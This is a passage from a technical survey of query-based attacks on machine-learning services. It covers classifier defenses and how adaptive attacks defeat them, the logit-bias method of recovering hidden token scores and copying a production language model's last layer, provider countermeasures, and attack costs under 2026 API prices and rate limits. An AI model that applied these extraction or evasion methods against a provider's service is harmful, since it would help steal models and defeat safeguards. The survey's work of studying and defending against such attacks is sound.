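1. It computes the logits and the lead as usual.
2. It divides the possible leads into intervals of length 6 and mirrors the lead around the midpoint of its interval. Between 0 and 6, a lead of 5 becomes 1 and a lead of 4 becomes 2.
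3. It works out how confident the model should be in its top class by temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides all logits by a constant tuned on other images.
4. It adjusts the logits in 100 small steps to bring the lead close to the mirrored value and the top score close to the corrected confidence.
5. It returns the scores for the adjusted logits.

The mirrored lead is never negative, so the label stays the same. But when the attacker finds a change that lowers the true lead from 5 to 4, the displayed lead rises from 1 to 2, so the attacker discards a useful change.

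The two goals in step 4 can conflict. Mirroring changes the cat photograph's lead from 1 to 5, so the top score must be 148 times the second-highest. With only five classes, "tiger cat" would need a score of at least 0.97, although its true score is 0.64. A model with 1,000 classes can spread the remaining probability over many more classes, which makes both goals easier to satisfy.

The table shows success rates for Square Attack with 2,500 queries, calculated from the accuracies that Chen, Huang and colleagues report. The input-noise defense adds random noise to each image before classifying it.

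| Dataset and L-infinity limit | No defense | Input noise | Adversarial training | AAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 99.9% | 46.0% | 22.5% | 15.0% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 88.0% | 32.9% | 22.9% | 19.0% |

AAA reduced the success rate of targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 from 97.0% to 3.4%. It was less effective against QueryNet, an attack that trains surrogate models on the service's outputs. QueryNet still succeeded on 48% of CIFAR-10 images.

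AAA also improved calibration, reducing the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy from 3.5 to 2.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and from 5.4 to 4.3 on ImageNet. However, AAA includes temperature scaling and the undefended models did not, so temperature scaling alone might give the same improvement. The calibration measure also averages over groups of images, so it can improve while some individual scores become less accurate.

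### Reversing the search

An attacker who suspects mirroring can look for changes that increase the displayed lead. When Chen, Huang and colleagues tried this with 100 queries on CIFAR-10, the success rate rose from 14% to 40%. They replaced the mirror with a smooth wave, so that the displayed lead sometimes moves with the true lead and sometimes against it. The reversed search succeeded against this version on about 19% of images.

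Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) defeated both versions in *Dashed Line Defense* by alternating between the two searches. Their attacker first tries to reduce the displayed lead. After a set number of consecutive failures, the attacker tries to increase the lead instead, and switches back when that search stalls too. Any stretch of the wave misleads only one search, so the other can make progress there.

They tested this and three other tactics on a WideResNet-50 network, using 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet pictures, an L-infinity limit of 0.05 and 2,500 queries. The last column of success rates is for their own defense.

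| Version of Square Attack | No defense | AAA, mirror | AAA, wave | Dashed Line Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.4% | 26.6% | 47.6% | 27.7% |
| Sometimes accepts a worse image | 63.6% | 29.2% | 44.2% | 35.2% |
| Accepts worse images less and less often | 41.9% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.1% |
| Reverses when it stalls | 94.1% | 77.8% | 63.2% | 28.1% |

Against the tactic that suited each defense least, AAA let through 77.8% or 63.2% of attacks and the Dashed Line Defense 39.1%.

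### The Dashed Line Defense

The new defense also divides the leads into intervals of length 6, but it uses two formulas in each. For a true lead L between 0 and 6, the service displays either

1.8 + 0.7 · L or 1.8 − 0.3 · L

and switches between them every 0.12 units of L. On a graph, the displayed lead forms two dashed lines that spread apart like a "less than" sign.

| True lead | Displayed lead |
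|---|---|
| 3.0 | 3.90 |
| 2.9 | 3.83 |
| 2.8 | 0.96 |
| 2.7 | 3.69 |
| 2.6 | 1.02 |

An attacker who reduces the displayed lead soon gets stuck at a true lead of 2.8, which is displayed as 0.96. Every smaller true lead in the interval is displayed as more than 0.96, so the attacker can get further only with a jump that changes the label. An attacker who reverses the search gets stuck in a similar way on the other line.

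Fu and colleagues prove that an ordinary search has very little chance against a randomized version of the defense, even with unlimited queries. If no step changes the lead by more than 0.5 and each formula is equally likely, their bound on the success rate is 0.05%. In their experiment, though, the ordinary attack succeeded against this version on almost 30% of images. The proof assumes that the image starts with a lead of at least 6, which the cat photograph doesn't have. It also assumes that every step is small, but Square Attack starts with large squares.

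A more serious weakness is that the displayed lead reveals the true one. Between 0 and 6, the first formula gives at least 1.8 and the second at most 1.8. An attacker who sees 3.69 therefore knows that the first formula applies, and (3.69 − 1.8) / 0.7 gives the true lead of 2.7. Likewise, 0.96 must come from the second formula, and (1.8 − 0.96) / 0.3 gives 2.8. Anyone who knows the formulas can recover the true lead from each answer and run the ordinary attack, which succeeded on 98.4% of images without a defense. An attacker could probably also work out the formulas by plotting the displayed lead for a series of images between two photographs. None of the four tactics in the table recovers the true lead, so 39.1% is not a worst case.

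### The Gradient Confusion Defense

AAA and the Dashed Line Defense change the lead without calculating which changes to the image would affect it. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* introduced the Gradient Confusion Defense in October 2026, which uses the model's parameters to calculate this. The service computes the true gradient of the lead, then searches for scores that would make an attacker infer a gradient pointing as far away from it as possible. It keeps the top class the same and tries to change the scores by at most 0.5 in total. The extra calculation makes each answer take about 15% longer.

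With 1,000 queries and an L-infinity limit of 0.05 on CIFAR-10, Square Attack succeeded on 99.4% of images without a defense, 43.4% with AAA and 30.7% with the Gradient Confusion Defense. AAA did better on an ImageNet vision transformer, where the attack succeeded on 26.7% of images with AAA and 33.8% with the Gradient Confusion Defense.

The paper also tests two adaptive versions of Square Attack on the vision transformer. One averages ten answers to each query, and the other, like Fu and colleagues' tactic, reverses direction when progress stalls. The two versions succeeded on 24.0% and 30.1% of images, respectively, which the paper presents as evidence of robustness. But the ordinary attack succeeded on 33.8%, so neither adaptation helped. Averaging could not have helped, because this defense gives the same answer every time. These tests therefore provide little evidence of how the defense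 would perform against an attack designed specifically for it.

The defense also changes an image's scores more than AAA does. The absolute changes added up to 0.58 on average, compared with 0.28 for AAA.

### Defenses that keep every label

These three defenses leave every label unchanged, so by the discard argument from the first section they cannot hinder a decision-based attack. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their defense has no effect on label-only attacks. Chen, Huang and colleagues exclude label-only attacks from their scope because these attacks needed thousands of queries when score-based attacks needed dozens. Newer label-only attacks such as DPAttack have since narrowed that gap, so an attacker facing one of these defenses would probably do better to ignore the scores.

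### Noise that flips labels near the boundary

To hinder such an attacker, the operator has to change some labels. One way is to add random noise to the scores before picking the top class. If the noise on each score follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the two highest scores differ by δ, the runner-up overtakes the top class with probability

Φ(−δ / (√2 · σ))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Park, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *Output Randomization*, use this reasoning to choose a noise level that rarely affects customers, although their printed formula divides by the variance where it should divide by the standard deviation.

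With σ at 0.01, the cat photograph keeps its label because its two highest scores are 0.40 apart. If the difference were 0.02, the label would flip 8% of the time, rising to 24% at 0.01 and 47% at 0.001. Most ordinary photographs have a clear top class, so the noise rarely changes their labels. It changes labels more often in decision-based attacks, which send most of their queries close to the boundary.

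A binary search can't recover from a wrong label. Suppose the boundary lies 40% of the way from the original photograph, a "tiger cat", to a misclassified image. When the attacker tests the midpoint, a service without noise returns a wrong class, and the search moves to the half nearer the original. If noise makes the service return "tiger cat" instead, the attacker searches the farther half, where every point is misclassified, and typically ends up near the midpoint. The attacker takes this point for the boundary, but the service gives nearly all probes around it the same label.

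The one-query tests in Sign-OPT and RayS have a similar problem. Sign-OPT submits images almost exactly at the boundary, where the returned label depends largely on noise. In RayS, one false "tiger cat" label is enough to make the attacker discard a useful flip.

Gradient estimates average over many labels, so they can tolerate some errors, but very short probes become almost useless. If each label is right with probability P, the attacker needs 1/(2P − 1)² times as many probes, by the cosine calculation used for HopSkipJump. With σ at 0.01, a probe that moves the two scores apart by 0.0001 returns the right label 50.3% of the time, so the attacker needs about 31,000 times as many probes. A probe 100 times as long returns the right label 76% of the time, so the attacker needs only 3.7 times as many. As with rounding, the attacker's main remedy is to use longer probes, provided the boundary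 is fairly flat over that distance.

### Output noise against OPT and Sign-OPT

Aithal and Li added noise to the scores and ran targeted label-only attacks with their usual settings. Noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.02 hardly affected accuracy on ordinary images. The table shows the attacks' success rates.

| Attack | No noise | σ = 0.0001 | σ = 0.001 | σ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, CIFAR-10 | 81% | 35% | 33% | 25% |
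| Sign-OPT, CIFAR-10 | 81% | 39% | 7% | 7% |
| OPT, ImageNet | 100% | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Sign-OPT, ImageNet | 100% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Ilyas and colleagues' label-only attack, ImageNet | 90% | 85% | 45% | 21% |

The ImageNet rates for OPT and Sign-OPT are all multiples of 10%, so those tests may have used very few images, but the effect is far too large to be chance. Ilyas and colleagues' attack held up best at low noise, probably because it already averages 50 labels for every probe, while OPT and Sign-OPT rely on single labels in their searches.

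These attacks were written for a service that always gives the same answer to the same input, so the results don't show how well an attacker who expects noise would do. Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021) adapted HopSkipJump to noisy outputs in *PopSkipJump*. Their attack adjusts its number of queries to the noise level to keep its adversarial examples as good as HopSkipJump's on a noiseless model. As the noise decreases, the number of queries approaches HopSkipJump's. They tested the attack on several kinds of noise, including existing randomized defenses, and found that these defenses added almost no robustness, although the attacker still needed extra queries.

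### Fresh noise and fixed noise

An attacker's simplest response to noisy labels is to send the same image several times and take the most common label. If each answer is right 76% of the time, the majority of five answers is right 91% of the time, and the majority of 15 almost 99%. Repetition works because the service draws new noise for every query. For noisy scores, Park and colleagues note that averaging k answers divides the variance of the noise by k, so cutting its typical size to a tenth takes 100 queries.

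An operator can prevent this by deriving the noise from the image, for example by seeding a random-number generator with the pixel values, so that repeating a query always returns the same answer. But if a tiny change to one pixel produces new noise, the attacker can send 15 almost identical images instead of 15 copies. HopSkipJump's probes all differ anyway, so this fixed noise averages out in its gradient estimates much as fresh noise does.

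### PredCoin

*PredCoin* (Guo, Yadlapalli and colleagues, 2021) adds noise only to queries that look like part of an attack. A small second network uses the three highest scores to flag images that seem to lie near the decision boundary. For a flagged image, the service returns the second most likely class half the time. On CIFAR-10, the detector wrongly flagged 2.2% of ordinary images and missed 2.4% of HopSkipJump's queries and 8.8% of the Boundary Attack's.

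The table shows median L2 distances after 30,000 queries in untargeted attacks, so larger numbers mean better protection. SFA, another label-only attack, flips signs at random.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, undefended | CIFAR-10, PredCoin | ImageNet, undefended | ImageNet, PredCoin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 0.17 | 1.67 | 2.7 | 11.3 |
| Sign-OPT | 0.11 | 1.53 | 1.1 | 9.8 |
| HopSkipJump | 0.10 | 0.56 | 1.0 | 8.4 |
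| SFA | 0.14 | 2.42 | 5.1 | 38.6 |

PredCoin made every attack much less effective. But HopSkipJump's L2 distance of 8.4 on ImageNet still means a typical change of about 5.5 levels out of 255 per color value, which is hard to see. The protection was stronger for L-infinity distance, where HopSkipJump's median on ImageNet rose from 0.007 to 0.137, or about 35 levels. PredCoin reduced accuracy on ordinary images by 1.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 6.3 on ImageNet.

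PredCoin gives a flagged image each of two labels half the time, whichever side of the decision boundary the image is on, so a majority vote doesn't reveal the side. But repeating a query does reveal whether the image is flagged, since only flagged images get mixed answers, and five random answers all agree just one time in 16. Guo and colleagues found that an attacker who repeats each query five or more times can largely defeat the defense by searching for the edge of the flagged region instead of the decision boundary. The resulting images fool the service only half the time, but an attacker may be able to resubmit them.

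Guo and colleagues therefore tested flips that depend on the image. Their rule adds up the outputs of the model's first layer and changes the label if the sum's last digit is even. This version mostly resisted repeated queries, although SFA still did well when it minimized L2 distance. The accuracy loss rose slightly, to 1.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 6.7 on ImageNet. Because the flips are fixed, if the rule gives a wrong label to an image near the original, it does so every time. An untargeted attacker who finds such an image has a reliable adversarial example that didn't exist before the defense.

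### Defending only low-confidence inputs

*Closing the Gap* (Zimmer, Andreina and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler test than PredCoin's detector. The service applies a defense only if the model's top score is below a threshold. A decision-based attack has to send queries near the decision boundary, where two classes tie and the top score can't exceed one half. Most ordinary photographs score well above the threshold, so the model classifies them as usual.

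They combined this rule with three existing defenses: adding noise to the image, randomly cropping and enlarging it, and compressing it as a JPEG. The table shows results for the noise defense on CIFAR-10, against untargeted PopSkipJump attacks with 20,000 queries and an L2 limit of 3. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the model classifies correctly.

| Noise level | Applied to | Clean accuracy | Images that withstood PopSkipJump |
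|---|---|---|---|
| None | no images | 95% | about 47% |
| 0.02 | all images | 94% | 53% |
| 0.02 | top score below 0.97 | 94% | 62% |
| 0.05 | all images | 82% | 71% |
| 0.05 | top score below 0.8 | 94% | 59% |
| 0.07 | all images | 65% | 60% |

Adding noise of 0.07 to every image reduced clean accuracy by 30 points. Adding noise of 0.05 only to low-confidence images gave nearly the same protection and reduced clean accuracy by one point. Zimmer and colleagues report that this rule improved protection against PopSkipJump by up to 9 points on CIFAR-10 and 20 points on CIFAR-100, while lowering clean accuracy by at most 2 points.

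SurFree, which searches along circles, relies on a model always giving the same answer to the same image, so noise easily defeats it. Zimmer and colleagues therefore tested it against JPEG compression, which changes a given image the same way each time. Restricting the compression to low-confidence images improved protection by up to 34 points on CIFAR-10 with almost no loss of clean accuracy. On ImageNet, the share of images that withstood SurFree rose from 61% without a defense to 82% with selective compression, while clean accuracy fell from 81% to 80%.

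The smaller losses in clean accuracy are well supported, because Zimmer and colleagues measured them on complete test sets. The gains in protection are much less certain. Each robustness rate comes from 100 images and has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and the best results come from trying many combinations of settings. With one JPEG setting on CIFAR-100, the share of images that withstood SurFree varied between 47% and 94% with no clear pattern as the threshold changed.

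The attacks also did surprisingly badly without a defense. PopSkipJump is supposed to match HopSkipJump on a noiseless model. In Guo and colleagues' test, HopSkipJump reached a median distance of 0.10 on CIFAR-10, though with 30,000 queries. Here PopSkipJump failed to get within a distance of 3 on almost half the undefended images. On ImageNet it failed on 97%, so a defense had almost no room to improve the result. A better-tuned attack might reduce the measured gains considerably.

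Even in these tests, adversarial training gave much stronger protection against PopSkipJump. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model with 91% clean accuracy withstood the attack on 83% of images, compared with 43% for selective cropping at about the same clean accuracy. Against SurFree, selective JPEG compression did slightly better than adversarial training, at 84% to 76%.

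## Token probabilities in language model APIs

A language model chooses each token from a fixed set, as a classifier chooses a class, so its operator also has to decide how much of the output to show. OpenAI and Google restricted their interfaces in early 2024 after *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) showed that customers could use them to copy part of a model. The aim was to copy the model, not to cause misclassification with adversarial examples, but the case tests the same restrictions: top-k scores, a single top score and label-only output.

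### Log probabilities and logit bias

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each position, it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary (about 100,000 tokens for GPT-4), converts the logits to probabilities with the softmax function, and picks a token. Services that show scores usually return the natural logarithms of these probabilities, called log probabilities or logprobs, and only for the k most likely tokens. A logprob of 0 means a probability of 100%, and −4.6 means about 1%.

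Many services also let customers set a logit bias, a number that the service adds to a chosen token's logit before the softmax. At OpenAI it ranges from −100, which practically bans a token, to 100, which practically forces it. When Carlini and colleagues ran their attack, one request could bias up to 300 tokens.

### Bringing a hidden token into the list

Suppose a model's vocabulary has only three tokens, and its logits for the next token are 4 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 0 for "fox". The service returns only the top two logprobs, so "fox" is hidden. The attacker repeats the request with a bias of 10 added to the logit for "fox".

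| Token | Displayed logprob, no bias | Displayed logprob, bias of 10 on "fox" |
|---|---|---|
| cat | −0.327 | −6.003 |
| dog | −1.327 | hidden |
| fox | hidden | −0.003 |

The bias changes every logprob, because the probabilities must still sum to one. But the log-softmax subtracts the same amount from every logit, so it preserves the differences between tokens. "Fox" is 6 ahead of "cat" with the bias, so it must be 4 behind without it, which gives a logprob of −4.327, or a probability of 1.3%.

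In general, if R is a visible reference token, i is the hidden token, B is the bias on i, and y stands for the logprobs displayed with the bias, the difference between the original logits z is

z_R − z_i = y_R − y_i + B

(The paper prints this with −B, which is a sign error.) OpenAI's list held five tokens, so an attacker could include the reference token and read four hidden tokens per query. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens therefore takes 25,000 queries.

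Carlini and colleagues also considered a much stricter service that returns only the top token's logprob and allows no bias except −1. The attacker can't push "fox" into view, but lowering its logit by 1 leaves slightly more probability for "cat", whose logprob rises from −0.3266 to −0.3182. If y and y′ are the top logprob before and after, the hidden probability is

p = (1 − e^(y − y′)) / (1 − 1/e)

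which again gives 1.3%, although "fox" never appears in an answer. The method is less precise, since an unlikely token barely moves the top score.

### Recovering a score from the chosen token alone

If the service returns only the chosen token (label-only output), the attacker sets the temperature to 0 so that the model always picks the token with the highest logit after the bias. The attacker then looks for the smallest bias that makes the model pick "fox".

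| Query | Bias on "fox" | Token returned | Gap between "cat" and "fox" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 50, 25, 12.5, 6.25 | fox each time | 0 to 6.25 |
| 5 | 3.125 | cat | 3.125 to 6.25 |
| 6 | 4.688 | fox | 3.125 to 4.688 |
| 7 | 3.906 | cat | 3.906 to 4.688 |
| 8 | 4.297 | fox | 3.906 to 4.297 |
| 9 | 4.102 | fox | 3.906 to 4.102 |
| 10 | 4.004 | fox | 3.906 to 4.004 |

Attackers use the same binary search to find an image classifier's decision boundary, but they learn only how far they moved the image. With a language model API, each query adds a known amount to a token's score, so attackers can work out the original gap between token scores from the amount at which the output switches.

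Searching for one token's logit at a time is slow because each query reveals at most one bit. Carlini and colleagues therefore biased many tokens at once. If the model returns "fox" over 300 other biased tokens, the biased logit of "fox" is at least as high as each of theirs. The attacker can combine such inequalities from many queries to narrow down all the logits. They measured how many queries each method needed and how precisely it recovered the logits.

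| What the service returns | Method | Queries per logit | Bits of precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5 logprobs | Large bias on four tokens | 0.25 | 23.0 |
| Top logprob only | Bias of −1 on one token | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| Chosen token only | Binary search, one token at a time | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Chosen token only | Many tokens at once | 3.7 | 18.0 |

Hiding every score therefore multiplied the number of queries by about 15. A faster method is unlikely to narrow the gap much. If the logits are independent and spread evenly over the allowed range, Carlini and colleagues' lower bound for 18 bits is about three queries per logit. Real logits cluster, which an attacker might be able to exploit.

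In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) describe the same leak, which they discovered independently. They estimate that getting a full set of scores takes 25,000 calls with logprobs and 800,000 without. The second figure is based on eight calls per token, but a binary search to their stated precision of one millionth takes 27, so the total should be about 2.7 million. The faster method that biases many tokens at once would reduce this to about 370,000, at slightly lower precision.

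### What the attackers copied

The last layer of a language model turns a hidden state of h numbers into one logit per token, where h is the model's width and is much smaller than the vocabulary. If a model had three tokens and a width of two, its logits for any third prompt would normally be a weighted sum of its logits for the first two. An attacker can collect logits for more and more prompts and count how many sets are linearly independent. The count stops rising at h.

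For five of six open models, the count was within one of the true width. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, the count was 757 instead of 768, because the model uses only 757 dimensions at its usual numerical precision.

An attacker can also use the same logits to recover the weights of the last layer, up to an unknown h-by-h matrix, where h is the model's hidden width. The attacker can't determine this matrix, because a different last layer would give identical outputs if the earlier layers were changed to match. Finding the width takes logits for slightly more than h tokens per prompt, but copying the layer takes logits for the whole vocabulary.

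With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues attacked five of its models using the top five logprobs.

| Model | Width | Queries and cost to find the width | Queries and cost to copy the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | under 2 million, $1 | under 20 million, $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | under 4 million, $2 | under 40 million, $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | under 4 million, $2 | not run, estimated at $12 |
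| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | not published | under 40 million, $200 | not run, estimated at $2,000 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | not published | under 40 million, $800 | not run, estimated at $8,000 |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. The copied layers of ada and babbage had a typical error of less than 0.001 per weight after the researchers corrected for the unknown matrix. They did not try the label-only methods on these models because of the cost. At the same price per query, making 15 times as many queries would raise the cost of finding gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's width from $200 to about $3,000.

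Finlayson and colleagues estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096, for under $1,000. They had to handle accidental noise, because OpenAI's API sometimes returned slightly different scores for the same request. They assumed each response came from one of a few fixed versions of the model's output, and told the versions apart by the gap between the two most likely unbiased tokens. With four versions, getting a full set of scores takes about 133,000 calls instead of 25,000.

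A stolen last layer has little immediate use. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to a second layer, because the layers before the last are not linear. Earlier extraction attacks had copied smaller classifiers more completely, but this one recovered exact information about a deployed language model through its standard API.

### Adjustable settings on a classifier

An attacker can recover a hidden score in the same way from any setting that shifts the score or the threshold it is compared with. Suppose an image service answers only "cat" or "not cat" but lets customers choose the score at which it says "cat". For a photograph with a hidden score of 0.6364, the attacker tries thresholds of 0.5 (cat), 0.75 (not cat), 0.625 (cat), 0.688 (not cat), 0.656 (not cat), 0.641 (not cat) and 0.633 (cat). After these seven label-only queries, the attacker knows that the score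 lies between 0.633 and 0.641.

An attacker looking for adversarial examples could use the threshold more efficiently by locating the original photograph's score to within 0.0001, which takes about 14 queries, and then leaving the threshold there. This puts a decision boundary at the photograph, where the attacker can estimate a gradient from labels, as at the edge of a plateau in rounded scores, provided the probes change the score by more than 0.0001. An operator can limit the leak by offering only a few fixed thresholds. With three, a customer learns only which of four ranges the score falls in.

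### How OpenAI and Google responded

According to the blog post *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the researchers notified the affected providers in December 2023. Google changed its service after a 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. Both companies limited the use of logprobs and logit bias together, which made the attack more expensive but not impossible. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models were not vulnerable.

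OpenAI's logit bias still affects which token the model picks but no longer changes the displayed logprobs, as a developer noted in the forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now*. In the three-token example, a bias of 10 now makes the model answer "fox", while the list still shows "cat" at −0.327 and "dog" at −1.327. Around the same time, the list grew from five tokens to 20, according to a user in *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*.

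The change had no effect on binary search, which needs only the chosen token. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) still describes OpenAI's interface as vulnerable to this method. The paper's attack uses the recovered scores to reconstruct hidden prompts.

Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, later copied the last layer of a small model from chosen tokens alone, again up to an unknown matrix. They also recovered the actual values of logits. Earlier attacks found only the differences between logits, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. But computers store large numbers with coarser spacing than small ones, so the rounding error after adding a bias depends on the logit's actual size. Under certain assumptions about the arithmetic, at most 52 queries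 recover two logits exactly. Chen and Gong tested this on 11 public models. A provider can prevent this particular leak by subtracting the highest logit from every logit before adding the bias.

Even without any logit bias, a list of 20 logprobs can reveal which number format a model uses for its logits. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues identified the format from one call by searching for a constant that, when added to all 20 logprobs, turns them into values the format can represent. They found that GPT-4 used 32-bit numbers and GPT-4o used a 16-bit format.

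Carlini and colleagues suggested replacing logit bias with a list of banned tokens. That would stop the attack only if the service also limited the length of the list or kept it from affecting the displayed scores. Otherwise, a customer in the three-token example could ban "cat" and read the gap between "dog" and "fox". The researchers also proposed adding noise to the logits, though this would make the outputs somewhat less useful. Storing Llama-7B's weights with 8 or 4 bits instead of 16 made no meaningful difference to the attack.

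### What the major providers expose in 2026

OpenAI's *Create chat completion* still lists logit bias from −100 to 100 and up to 20 logprobs per position, but warns that support varies by model. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove logprobs unless they set the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't, so customers can't get logprobs from those two. The guide gives no reason for the restriction, which may be unrelated to model theft. The same rule applies to temperature, and without a temperature of 0 the chosen token is partly random, which makes a binary search harder.

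Anthropic exposes the least information about token probabilities. Its OpenAI-compatible interface ignores requests for logprobs and logit bias, and always returns an empty logprobs field, according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*.

In *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, Dong (2025) announced logprobs for the chosen token and its top alternatives on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform. But one developer reports on Google's forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, that the two newer models no longer return them, although Gemini 2.5 Flash does. The forum post is not an official statement.

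### Which uses were lost

OpenAI's 2024 change broke a common way of scoring multiple-choice answers. One developer had set a bias of 100 on the letters A to E so that the five tokens shown would be exactly those letters. After the change, words such as "The" and "Option" replaced some of them. The longer list of 20 tokens makes it more likely that all five letters appear, but doesn't guarantee it.

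Customers can still use logit bias to steer the text, such as by banning words or restricting the model to certain answers. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) uses a learned set of biases to adapt a model whose weights are hidden. Carlini and colleagues considered removing logit bias altogether the simplest defense, but doing so would also end these uses.

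Developers who switch to OpenAI's reasoning models also lose logprobs as a measure of the model's confidence. In the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a developer asks for another way to measure it, and someone replied that OpenAI had not offered logprobs for any reasoning model since the first, o1-preview. Outside auditors lose a tool too, since Finlayson and colleagues showed how to use full token scores to identify which model a service is running and detect unannounced updates. Chauvin, in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, asks providers to return logprobs for this purpose, at least for open-weight and less advanced models, where theft isn't a threat.

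## What the queries cost an attacker

The price of a call and the service's rate limit determine how much money and time a given number of queries takes. In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues gave the price of Clarifai's detector for "not safe for work" images as at least $2.40 per 1,000 calls, after a free allowance of 2,500. Google's limit for Cloud Vision was 1,800 requests a minute. The table applies both figures to three median query counts from earlier sections and ignores the free allowance.

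| Attack | Goal | Output | Queries | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues | Targeted | Label only | 2.7 million | $6,480 | 25 hours |
| Ilyas and colleagues | Targeted | Top label and its score | 49,624 | $119 | 28 minutes |
| RayS | Untargeted | Label only | 296 | $0.71 | 10 seconds |

The first two attacks are targeted and the third is untargeted, which is much easier, so the last row doesn't show that label-only attacks became 9,000 times cheaper between 2018 and 2020.

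The first two rows allow a fair comparison because both attacks had the same goal and the same classifier. The same group's attack needed 11,550 queries, or $28, when all scores were visible. Hiding everything but the label added about $6,450 per altered image. Most of that increase came from an inefficient algorithm. Brunner and colleagues' improved Boundary Attack would cost about $13 per image, although it used a surrogate model and allowed larger changes to the image.

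The average query count is better than the median for estimating the cost of altering many images, because a few difficult images can take a large share of the queries. RayS averaged 574 queries per success, so 1,000 successes would cost about $1,400 and take a little over five hours.

### Prices and limits in 2026

Classification has become cheaper since 2018. Clarifai now charges $1.20 per 1,000 requests to a pre-trained image classifier, half the earlier price. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition pricing* lists $1.00 per 1,000 images for the first million in a month and $0.80 for the next few million. Google Cloud's *Cloud Vision pricing* listed label detection at $1.50 per 1,000 images in September 2025, with the first 1,000 each month free. That price probably still applies, since Google Cloud's *Vision AI* showed the same free allowance and volume discount threshold in October 2026. Hive charges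 more, at $3.00 per 1,000 requests for image moderation, while Oracle's *AI Vision Pricing* works out to $0.25 per 1,000 images for classification.

| Provider | 2.7 million queries | 49,624 queries | 296 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hive | $8,100 | $149 | $0.89 |
| Google Cloud | $4,050 | $74 | $0.44 |
| Clarifai | $3,240 | $60 | $0.36 |
| AWS | $2,360 | $50 | $0.30 |
| Oracle | $675 | $12 | $0.07 |

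The prices in the table are based on query counts that researchers measured on ImageNet networks, so an attack on one of these services could need more or fewer queries. The prices also exclude free allowances and credits, which can cover the smaller attacks entirely. New customers can get up to $300 in credits from Google and up to $200 from AWS. Either sum pays for about 200,000 calls, enough for four attacks of 49,624 queries or roughly 350 successful RayS attacks.

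Rate limits haven't become much stricter. Google Cloud still sets a default of 1,800 label-detection images a minute. The limit counts images, not requests, so batching up to 16 images in a request doesn't speed up an attack. AWS sets separate limits for each region (*Amazon Rekognition endpoints and quotas*). AWS Fundamentals' *AWS Amazon Rekognition Service Limits* lists a label-detection default of 50 calls a second in Northern Virginia, Oregon and Ireland, and 5 elsewhere. Clarifai's pay-as-you-go plan allows 100 requests a second but only 100,000 a month.

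| Default limit | 2.7 million queries | 49,624 queries | 296 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, 1,800 a minute | 25 hours | 28 minutes | 10 seconds |
| AWS, 50 a second | 15 hours | 17 minutes | 6 seconds |
| AWS, 5 a second | 6 days | 2.8 hours | 59 seconds |
| Clarifai, 100 a second and 100,000 a month | 27 monthly allowances | 8 minutes | 3 seconds |

The times are minimums because they assume the attacker always has another image ready to send. HopSkipJump comes close to this because it can submit a whole batch of probes at once, but RayS usually has to wait for one answer before choosing the next image. If each answer took a fifth of a second, RayS's 296 queries would take about a minute under any of these limits.

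Only Clarifai's monthly cap would seriously hinder the largest attack, and its enterprise plan has no such cap. Google and AWS customers can also ask for higher limits. Stopping RayS would require a far lower cap. Even the 500 queries a day that Zhou and colleagues were allowed on JD SnapShop would be enough for a typical RayS attack, although the 2.7 million queries would take almost 15 years at that rate.

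### When the total is the wrong measure

Money is a reasonable measure of query cost when a company sells classifications, because the company charges the same for every image whatever the answer. On a social media site that filters uploads, uploading is usually free, but each image the filter catches counts against the account, and repeated violations can get the account suspended. The site's output is already close to label-only, since the uploader mainly learns whether the filter blocked the image.

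Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, propose a measure for this situation that counts flagged queries separately:

cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

Here c₀ is the base cost of any query, and c_flagged is the additional cost when the classifier assigns the image to a forbidden class. The additional cost therefore applies to harmless images that the classifier flags by mistake, but not to adversarial examples that evade it.

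The table shows the median number of queries that five existing attacks on a ResNet-50 network needed to reach either an L2 distance of 10 (a typical change of about 6.6 levels per color value) or an L-infinity distance of 8/255. Each attack had to make the network assign the photograph to any class other than its original one.

| Attack | Distance | Total queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|
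| OPT | L2 | 9,731 | 4,975 (51%) |
| Boundary Attack | L2 | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) |
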